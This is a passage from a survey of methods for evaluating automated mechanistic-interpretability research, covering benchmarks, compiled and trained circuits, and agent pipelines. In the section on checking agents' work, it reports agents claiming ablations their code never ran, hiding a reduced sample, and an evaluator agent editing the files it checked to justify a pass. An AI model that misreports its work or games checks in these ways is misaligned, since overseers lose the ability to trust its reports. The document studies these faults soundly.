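The silhouette score then measures how well a set of groups fits these distances. For each head, a is the average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

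(b − a) / max(a, b),

which ranges from −1 to 1. A head with a = 0.10 and b = 0.15 scores 0.33, and swapping the two distances would give −0.33. The score for the whole grouping is the average over heads:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
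| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Greater-Than is missing from these results because all the heads in its published circuit belong to one group, leaving no second group to compare them with.

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, so the measure picks up some of the structure that people found. On average, the agent's groups also scored higher than random ones, but they did not beat the published groups on any circuit. Its best run scored higher than the published groups on three circuits, though choosing the best of several runs favours the agent. Groups with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups, except for IOI in Pythia-160M, where the correlation was 0.034.

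The measure doesn't test whether a description is true. An agent could put the three name movers together, call them "punctuation heads", and get full credit for the group. The measure also excludes MLP layers and cannot show whether the circuit is complete. Two heads that hardly affect the output may look similar whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. The measure doesn't detect memorization either, since an agent that copied the published IOI groups from memory would score the same 0.21 as one that inferred them. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that leaves some of the problems unsolved.

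### Checking how the agent reached its answer

Another approach is to examine the research itself. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, a system based on Claude Code that evaluates interpretability research by reading the report and running the code. It uses yes-or-no checklists to assess three properties:

- coherence: whether the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions agree
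- reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a new session that cannot see the report gets the same results
- generalizability: whether the finding holds in at least one new case, such as another model or another prompt

They applied it to 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent tried to replicate known results. In another ten, the agent investigated open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The remaining ten were human-written code repositories. The agent received the hypothesis to test with each replication task, so the replications were strongly guided.

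The IOI replication shows that such guidance can lead to a false conclusion. The agent's report claimed that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. A check of the plan against the code found no fault because the agent had carried out every step. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have drawn on published work in its training data. Its instructions also included the hypothesis, so the false conclusion could have come from either source.

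Other faults appeared only in the code. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk on an early version of the system, described agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. On an IOI-style problem, one agent's "validation" only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had been given. In the acronym replication, the agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 from the full dataset.

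To check MechEvalAgent, three of its developers evaluated the same projects with the same checklists. Their judgments matched MechEvalAgent's more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the developers found, plus 51 that they had missed. When it could not run the code, or could read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. Only one person evaluated each project, which weakens the comparison. Bai and colleagues also counted a problem if it appeared in any of MechEvalAgent's three runs, which makes it easier to find extra ones.

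Running the code shows whether a result is real, but not where the hypothesis came from. An agent could remember the name movers from its training, write correct code to test them, and report the results honestly. Its report would pass every check for coherence and reproducibility. Zhang and Li argue more generally that two agents can take identical steps on the original data and still respond differently when the data change, so no evaluation of a single run can distinguish them.

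Reading an agent's reasoning can still expose bad research habits. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) evaluated agents in eight scientific domains, none of them interpretability, and analysed samples of their written reasoning. In 68% of the samples, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. The agent revised a belief in response to a contradictory result in only 26%. Newer models may reason better than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but scoring only their final answers would not show whether they do.

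Researchers can also require an agent to record how its beliefs change. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent states how strongly it believes each hypothesis and links every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. In the runs it reports, planning alone never led an agent to do this. Such a record would show when an agent first proposed that head 9.9 copies names, and whether any result had already suggested it. But the agent writes the record itself, so it could attach a remembered answer to whichever experiment happened to fit.

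Automated evaluators have similar faults. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access. It also tended to pass unclear cases. Tan acknowledged that his team did not know how to evaluate the evaluator. Researchers could partly address this by planting known errors in sound projects, such as an ablation that the report describes but the code never runs, and counting how many the evaluator finds.

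## Held-out circuits and models with built-in answers

One way to find out whether a method depends on knowing the answer is to test it on a circuit it has not seen. Machine-learning researchers do something similar with held-out data, which they set aside during development and use only for the final test. This is harder with circuits, because a circuit can be new to the method and familiar to everyone else involved. "Held out" has at least three meanings here:

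- Nobody used the circuit to train the method or tune its settings.
- The circuit is absent from the training data of the language model that runs the method, if there is one.
- The people who designed the method and the test did not know the circuit when they fixed the procedure.

For example, if a search algorithm was tuned only on IOI, the Greater-Than circuit is held out in the first sense. But a recent language model's training data probably includes the 2023 paper on that circuit, and the algorithm's designer has probably read the paper. Splitting the data therefore ensures only that a circuit is held out in the first sense. The second sense requires a circuit that nobody had described when developers collected the language model's training data, and the third requires designers to finalize their procedure before they know the answer.

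### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers can also build a circuit themselves, so that the answer is certain and doesn't depend on earlier detective work. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe how their compiler does this. It takes programs written in RASP, a small language with two main kinds of instruction. Elementwise instructions work on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Select-aggregate instructions pick out certain positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does. The program behind the model that Miller and colleagues examined, which reports what share of the characters so far are "x", has three lines:

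```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the first line's values over the selection, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns such a program into a transformer in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
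2. List the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
3. Translate each node separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, often a plain lookup table. In a select-aggregate operation, the selection determines a head's query and key weights, and the averaging determines its value and output weights.
4. Assign the pieces to layers so that each one comes after whatever it depends on.
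5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and stack the layers.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the resulting model, one MLP layer computes is_x and one head computes the average. A method that reports anything else is wrong, and we can tell this without relying on an earlier analysis.

But a compiled model is unusually easy to interpret, since each variable has its own dimensions and the compiler labels them all. Lindner and colleagues warn that tools could exploit this, and they call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". RASP also can't express components that only make a word more or less likely, as the name movers and negative name movers do in IOI. A good method can also do badly on compiled models, because some methods may rely on features that only trained models have.

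Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" model went from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The model seemed to have switched to a different way of encoding where each number should go, in which case the program no longer describes exactly how the model works.

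### Training a network to keep a known circuit

InterpBench is a collection of small transformers whose training objective includes the circuit they should implement. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, by Khan, Kohli and colleagues, describes how strict interchange intervention training produces them. The method starts from a Tracr model and assigns each of its working parts to a component of a new network, which then learns its own weights.

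Suppose the inputs are "xacx" and "axxa". If the program runs on the first input but takes its is_x values from the second (0, 1, 1, 0), it returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Training pushes the network to return the same numbers when the output of its is_x component comes from the second input. It also penalises any influence from components outside the circuit. In the trained "x" model, the first MLP layer detects the letter and one head in the second layer computes the average. According to Khan and colleagues, the weights and activations of these networks are close to those of naturally trained transformers.

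The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) provides some evidence on whether success on such a model carries over to an ordinary one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored the same search methods on ordinary language models and on an IOI model that they had trained, in the style of InterpBench, to use a known circuit. They scored recovery of the known circuit by the area under the ROC curve, where higher is better. The correct circuits in the ordinary models are not known for certain, so there they measured how far the faithfulness of a method's circuits was from 1, in either direction, averaged over circuit sizes from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Zero is the best score, and a method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size would score 0.2.

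| Method | Built-in IOI circuit (higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Most of the methods beat random scores on the built-in circuit, but their ranking there is a poor predictor of their ranking on GPT-2 small. EAP-IG ties on the built-in circuit with information flow routes, a method that compares one component's output with another's input without intervening on the model, but their results are far apart on GPT-2 small. Exact patching does worse than random scores on one model and best on the other.

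Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring, since one column measures overlap and the other measures faithfulness. The GPT-2 small evaluation also replaced activations with counterfactual ones, which favours methods that search in the same way. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Even so, a good score on a built-in circuit seems to be a reason to keep testing a method, but a weak reason to prefer it to another.

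### An agent tested on 84 built-in circuits

Built-in circuits have a further advantage when the task is to explain components, because the program records what each one is for. Published role labels can be doubtful, as Haklay and colleagues found in Pythia-160M and the Entity Tracking circuit. For AgenticInterpBench, released in June 2026, Khan and colleagues took 84 InterpBench models and traced each of the 163 components in the models' circuits back to a line of the program. Each component then received one of five role labels and a short description. They left out InterpBench's two IOI models because an agent might remember the IOI circuit.

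Their agent, HyVE (for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), receives the list of components in the circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but nobody tells it what the task is. It takes one component at a time through a loop:

1. Observe. The agent plans and runs code that records how the component behaves, without interfering with it.
2. Hypothesise. It proposes what the component does, in its own words.
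3. Validate. It designs and runs an experiment that must include an intervention, such as an ablation or a patch, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, or if the result is ambiguous, it returns to the second step with the failed hypothesis on record.

The agent is allowed up to three hypotheses per component and five attempts at running code in each observation or validation stage. It sees the five role labels only after it has finished with every component, so it can't base its hypotheses on them.

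On the "x" model, a version running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the first MLP layer's output was nearly the same for every letter except "x", where it was very different. It guessed that the layer detects "x". It then replaced the layer's output for an "x" with the output for another letter, which moved the model's answer about 97% of the way to its answer for the other letter. The reverse replacement moved the answer 99% of the way to the answer for "x".

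Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the descriptions, and the lower of their two scores counted. The last row of the table covers only 17 components, which people rated by hand.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
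| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

A score of 67% on the role labels proves little. Three of the five labels apply only to MLP layers and the other two only to attention heads. Labelling every MLP layer a "mapper" and every head an "aggregator", the most common label for each, would be correct for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without running anything, although an agent wouldn't know in advance which labels were common. The component descriptions are harder to guess, and the best score on them is 0.59.

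Describing the whole task correctly is also weak evidence about the circuit, because a method may be able to work out the task from the input-output examples alone. HyVE is instructed to follow the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the models, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Each described the task correctly 76.7% of the time, but Claude Code made a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the model.

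Removing the validation loop lowered HyVE's accuracy on whole tasks by 14 percentage points with Gemini and 10 with Claude, but only 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. Removing the observation stage had broadly similar effects. Khan and colleagues did not remove both at once, so it is unclear how well each language model would have done with only the examples and the component list.

### Where validation failed

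The agents usually had more trouble testing their hypotheses than forming them. A human rater judged that the agent's own observations fully supported 94% of the hypotheses from each of the three proprietary models, compared with 41% of Qwen's. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only about half its code ran. Common faults included arrays of the wrong shape and positions miscounted because the agent had overlooked the marker at the start of each input. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans were more likely to test something other than the hypothesis.

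For the averaging head in the "x" model, one plan was to ablate the head and check whether the output got worse. This test could show that the head matters, but not whether it attends evenly to all earlier positions, as it does, or mainly to the "x" positions, as one agent's final description wrongly claimed. When an agent found no support for any of its three hypotheses, HyVE kept the last one as a tentative explanation, so the scores also include explanations that never passed a test.

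AgenticInterpBench comes closest to holding out its circuits in the second sense. No interpretability paper had assigned these roles to these components, and the wide range of tasks makes recall less likely. But some of the programs aren't new. The "x" program has been public since Lindner and colleagues used it as their main example in 2023, and a language model that recognised the task could guess that one component detects the letter and another takes the average.

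It is less clear whether the circuits were held out in the first sense. HyVE has no trained parameters of its own, but people wrote its prompts and helper code, and Khan and colleagues don't report setting any circuits aside during that work. The circuits were not held out in the third sense, because the same team wrote the answers, chose the labels and designed the agent.

### Three-number addition in Llama-3-8B

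Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B. In 2025, Mamidanna and colleagues had published a circuit that this model uses to complete sums like "A+B+C=", where each letter stands for a number from 0 to 100. Khan and colleagues gave HyVE ten components. Six contribute to the answer or can take over when others fail. The other four look important because their outputs seem to point towards the right answer, but removing any one of them alone hardly affects the model. An agent that judged components only by their outputs would give these four a role they don't have.

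| Language model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Three people rated the descriptions by majority vote. Gemini's descriptions had been rated best on the built-in circuits by a small margin, but here they were wrong about seven of the ten components. Gemini often mistook a signal that only accompanies the right answer for a cause. The ranking from the built-in circuits therefore did not hold on this natural circuit. This is only one circuit, but the comparison is direct because the same agent described both kinds.

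Claude revised its hypothesis about one of the heads after an ablation test. The head attends mostly to the third number, so Claude first guessed that it was a main carrier of that number. Ablating the head made no difference to accuracy, which refuted the guess. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, needed only when two other heads were missing. When it ablated all three together, accuracy fell much further than when it ablated only the other two.

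Khan and colleagues say the addition study appeared after the developers' reported training cutoffs for the three proprietary models, which makes recall less likely. Recall is also less likely because the study had not assigned roles to individual components. Khan and colleagues worked out those roles themselves, using interventions on 99 sums. This is therefore a better test than IOI could be in the second sense. It does not qualify in the third sense, because the team knew the roles it was scoring against and one member, Ziyu Yao, had worked on the original study.

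### A pruning policy that transfers to new behaviours

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, held circuits out mainly in the first sense. (The account here follows the paper's later version, as the first describes a different experiment.) ACDC and EAP-IG start afresh on every behaviour, whereas MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that learns how to prune. At each step the policy removes a batch of connections or all the remaining connections out of one component, or it stops. The reward for each cut is the change in

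(1 − k/3000) − 5 × max(0, target − f),

where k is the number of connections left and f is the circuit's faithfulness. Here f is 1 minus the KL divergence from the full model, divided by the divergence with every connection cut. Removing 300 connections therefore adds 0.1, and letting faithfulness fall 0.02 below the target takes the same amount away.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. These came from only three families (IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion), with four differently worded versions of each. Khadka then tested it on seven other behaviours, first with its parameters frozen and then with brief training on each behaviour.

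| Behaviour | Connections, frozen policy | Published components included, frozen policy | Connections after extra training | Faithfulness after extra training | Connections, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 628 | 7 of 7 | 390 | 0.995 | 67 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 11 of 12 | 440 | 0.937 | 163 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 7 of 8 | 445 | 0.957 | 103 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 5 of 5 | 290 | 0.920 | 108 |
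| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 9 of 9 | 700 | 0.943 | 155 |
| Country and capital | 753 | None published | 650 | 0.892 | 113 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 3 of 3 | 700 | 0.933 | 217 |

The frozen policy's circuit for pronouns had a faithfulness of 0.997. Its circuits for the syllogisms, capitals and multiple choice scored between 0.83 and 0.87. ACDC's circuits in the last column are the smallest that reached at least 0.9, except for capitals, where its best score was 0.72.

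The frozen policy included 42 of the 44 published components, which were mostly attention heads. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, and a circuit of 628 connections could include all of them. Khadka does not report how many other components each circuit included, or how many of the published ones a random circuit of the same size would contain. Random circuits had a faithfulness of about zero, so the choice of connections clearly matters, but that result does not measure the recovery of particular heads.

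A comparison of starting points gives better evidence of transfer. Khadka trained a second policy from scratch on each of the seven behaviours, for 200 rounds instead of 80. Its circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those of the first policy, which had already trained on the other twelve behaviours, and on six of the seven they were comparably faithful or less so. The first policy is unlikely to have learned a list of heads, because its input describes each connection by its estimated importance, its layers and the types of component it joins, but not by head number. It could not have memorised, for example, that head 9.9 is a name mover.

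### What the pruning policy did not have to do

The policy received only the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranked highest out of about 32,000, so EAP-IG had removed more than 90% of them before the policy made its first cut. Khadka acknowledges that this filtering already does part of the discovery.

To see what the policy added, Khadka compared its circuits for ten behaviours, three of them from the training families, with circuits made of the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG connections. On nine behaviours, the policy's circuit was at least as faithful. Between 30% and 50% of its connections ranked too low to be in the EAP-IG circuit, and deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. The policy therefore did more than copy the ranking, but it also had more chances to find a faithful circuit. For each behaviour, it made sixteen attempts, using about 2,500 runs of the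 model, and kept the most faithful result.

A person had also set up each behaviour before the policy began, with 20 pairs of original and counterfactual prompts and a success metric. EAP-IG used these to rank the connections, using the logit difference except for multiple choice, where it used KL divergence. So a behaviour can be new to the policy even though someone has already made the hard decisions about it.

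Some of the design also depended on results from the test behaviours. Khadka chose 3,000 as the smallest pool that kept faithfulness at 0.9 or above for every behaviour, which appears to include the seven in the test. Khadka left out induction, which has a well-known circuit, because it would have needed a pool of around 16,000. The preselection was therefore already known to work on the seven behaviours tested.

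MechRL's frozen results meet the first meaning of held out, apart from the choice of pool size. The results after extra training don't, because by then the policy has been trained on the behaviour being tested. The second meaning hardly applies, because MechRL doesn't use a language model, which might remember the literature, to propose the circuit. The results don't meet the third meaning for the six behaviours with published components. Nobody had published a sparse circuit for capitals, so there was no list of heads to aim for, but also none to check the result against.

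### Private test sentences and fixed counterfactuals

MIB addresses a different risk, that researchers fit their methods to the test data. It has public data for training, tuning and testing, plus a private test set that entrants never see. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used MIB, in which entrants upload either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component, and the organisers then measure faithfulness. For IOI, the private sentences contain names and objects that appear nowhere in the public training and test sets.

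This guards against two kinds of false success. A circuit that works only for "Mary" and "John" will do badly on unfamiliar names, and an entrant who tries fifty versions of a method and picks the one with the best public score will lose whatever part of that score was luck. But the private set holds out only sentences. The behaviour and the model are the same as in the public data, and the mechanism presumably is too. The score also doesn't depend on how an entrant found the circuit, so someone could start from Wang and colleagues' published list of heads and have the result scored like any other.

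Two of MIB's four tasks are better protected against prior knowledge. Mueller and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the school science questions in ARC, because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them. They describe their work as the first causal investigation of how language models answer ARC questions. Designers, entrants and language models had no published ARC circuit to draw on. Faithfulness can still be measured without a published circuit, but it has the weaknesses that Geng and colleagues found, including on models with built-in circuits.

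Even on these tasks, people had ideas about the mechanism. In a separate part of MIB, entrants look for a variable that Mueller and colleagues proposed in advance. For two-digit addition, this variable is the "carry", which is 1 when the units add up to more than nine. The methods Mueller and colleagues tried located it no better than chance in one model and only slightly better in another, and they concede that the models may have no such variable. But entrants score points only by locating it, so a method that correctly found no such variable would get no credit.

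MIB also fixes the counterfactuals for each prompt, so that all entrants face the same test. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of counterfactuals largely defines the task. In the multiple-choice tasks, for example, some counterfactuals change the letters of the answers or their order, which directs the search towards components that handle letters and positions.

MIB therefore can't show whether a method could find a useful counterfactual on its own, or whether its circuit would still work under a different one. Entrants can search in other ways, but they have little reason to, because in Mueller and colleagues' tests, circuits found with the benchmark's counterfactuals scored better than those found with average or specially optimised replacement values.

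## Unfamiliar tasks and counterfactuals the method builds itself

When nobody names the behaviour or writes contrasting prompts, the method has to group the examples and select comparisons itself, and there is no existing answer to check its results against. Marks, Rager and colleagues removed both kinds of help in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) because earlier methods fitted a model's internals to researchers' existing hypotheses, using data the researchers had chosen, which is of little use for behaviour nobody expects.

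### Behaviours found by clustering

Marks and colleagues searched for circuits of features, which are smaller units than heads. They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. An error term accounts for the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

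The pipeline took a large body of text and a small language model, Pythia-70M, and worked in four steps:

1. Treat each place in the text as an example, consisting of the preceding words and the token that actually came next.
2. Turn each example into a list of numbers. One option is the gradient of the correct token's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, which shows how training on that example would change the model. Other options use the features' activations or gradients.
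3. Group examples with similar lists, using a clustering algorithm.
4. For each cluster, estimate how much −log P(correct token) would rise if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.

Zero ablation makes a second prompt unnecessary. If zeroing a feature cut the correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the feature's effect would be the resulting rise in −log P, which is ln 2, or about 0.69. But −log P is a broader measure than the logit difference, so on IOI a feature that makes all names more likely would count as part of the circuit.

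The pipeline produced thousands of clusters, each with its own circuit. One cluster contained sequences such as numbered chapters, and another contained places where "to" comes next, as in "should be allowed to". Each looked like a single behaviour, but its circuit contained several mechanisms. For the sequences, the model used general features for continuing a sequence along with narrower ones that recognize a repeated pattern, such as an "A" that was followed by "3" earlier in the text. Automatic clustering doesn't guarantee one mechanism per dataset any more than hand-picking does.

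Marks and colleagues judged these results mostly by inspection. They noted that the circuits included features involved in succession and induction, which earlier researchers had studied using hand-made data. Nobody had told the pipeline to look for either, so this rediscovery was less guided than most. But a few good examples do not show how many of the thousands of clusters were meaningful, and the team called evaluating them an open problem. They measured faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, a task they had chosen themselves and for which they had contrasting pairs.

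Another experiment gives stronger evidence that circuits found without pairs can be useful. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender was a perfect shortcut. The classifier's circuit in Pythia-70M had 67 features. The researchers read examples of each and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. However, the researchers knew that gender was the shortcut, which would have made the relevant features easier to spot.

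### Explaining odd responses by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the writing of contrasts, a step that most circuit methods leave to people. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), was released in August 2026. It explains a model's response by something in the prompt, but does not identify the heads or features responsible, so it does not find circuits.

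1. Sample. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response.
3. Investigate. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
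4. Verify. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed that the highest was 9. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The agent concluded that Gemma had relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

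Karvonen and colleagues use the measured change as the correct answer when they test other methods, but not the written explanation. Another of their cases shows why. Given the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" stopped this. The proposed explanation was that a crew is a concrete group of beneficiaries, while fans are a diffuse one. But a crew is also made up of colleagues, while fans are mostly strangers. The measured effect is the same whichever difference caused it, so this edit can't show which explanation is right.

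The pipeline turns each chosen edit into a claim that it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the pipeline discards everything in between. With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most

√(2 × 0.25 / 30) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a change of 50.

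Several safeguards limit the agent's influence on the result. The yes/no question stays fixed throughout an investigation, so the agent cannot redefine the behaviour when an experiment goes badly. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the question to each response. Sonnet also describes each edit without knowing its effect, so the description can't hint at the answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reuses the pipeline to make training data, keeps this precaution. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered the claims, keeping 1,294 of 4,433 for Gemma after removing those with vague mechanisms, balancing true and false claims, and dropping edits that a second agent could not reproduce or that changed several things at once.

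Nobody chose the individual behaviours, but people still influenced what counted as unexpected. Screening took more manual work than any other part of the pipeline, because the screener kept flagging dull and repetitive cases when it had only written criteria. The team reviewed its choices over many rounds and built up a pool of 185 examples to guide it.

### What reading activations added

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether information from inside the model helps predict the outcomes. A predictor agent saw the original conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; or a sparse autoencoder with a written label for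 each feature. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the 1,294 Gemma claims, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

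None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was similar with Qwen3-8B as the model under study. The tools did influence the predictor, changing Opus's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of the claims. Most of these changes were towards "the edit has no effect", which improved accuracy on edits that did nothing and reduced it on edits that changed the behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only three.

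This doesn't show that circuit methods would fail too. The predictor could read activations but not alter them, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment being predicted. That rule excludes activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the causal link may require access to weights or circuits, though they think better tools might be able to read it from activations.

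The test also favours anyone who reads the prompt carefully, since every cause in it can be changed by editing the prompt. In a blog post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, whereas Anthropic applies these tools to harder questions, such as whether a model knew it was concealing misbehaviour. They still advise treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive. A commentary with the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, calls the test fair and counts its result against the tools, but says that interpretability is more promising where suitable prompts are hard to write. It gives the example of a model that behaves well because it has silently recognized a test.

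Thinking of the right hypothesis may be easier than confirming it. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed researchers to the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predated the publication, and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have helped the models. But if such guesses are easy to produce, a method's ability to propose a plausible hypothesis is weak evidence that it can make discoveries.

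### Withholding the findings of published papers

CHIVE's pipeline has to find something worth explaining, whereas Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI agents the research question. Their system, Station, has six agents that choose their own lines of research, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read. The agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For each of three conference papers, Du and Chung provided the main question and the experimental materials, but withheld the answer and turned off web access.

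Two of the papers are about the internals of trained networks. One examines whether an agent that learned a box-pushing game by trial and error forms plans, and the other how recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, represent time. The third examines whether a language model's outputs have low-rank structure, meaning that its outputs for one text can be approximated from its outputs for others. Before any runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. A report earned credit for an item only if it stated the finding and gave experimental evidence for it. Du and Chung compared Station with two other research systems, which had at least as much time for experiments.

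| Task | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 (three language models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in the box-pushing agent | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Low-rank structure | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Time in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station did best on the more basic findings. On the planning task, it recovered 99% of the items about detecting plan-like information in the network, but only about 60% of those about altering the plans by intervention. It missed the finding that the network plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets. On the third task, it recovered 7% of the items about how nonlinear networks abruptly forget old information.

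The agents also had some guidance, even though the findings were withheld. They were asked whether the network forms plans and how "these plans" guide its behaviour, so they knew what kind of structure to look for. Some items concern technique, such as reading the information from the memory cells of the network's layers. An agent studying that network would have good reason to try those cells, although the other systems' low scores show that success was far from guaranteed.

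Contamination is harder to exclude. The models' training data ended between January 2025 and January 2026, and the planning paper appeared in April 2025, so some models may have been trained on it. Du and Chung acknowledge this, but report that asking the models directly recovered few of the findings. The comparison systems also did poorly, although they ran on the same language models, so memory alone is unlikely to explain Station's scores. A vague memory could still have led an agent to try a particular experiment, which would then have supplied the required evidence.

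GPT-5.5 graded the reports. As a check, one of the planning paper's authors graded six reports without knowing which system had written each, and agreed with the automatic grades on 64 of 66 items. The designers were not blind, however, because Chung also co-wrote the planning paper.

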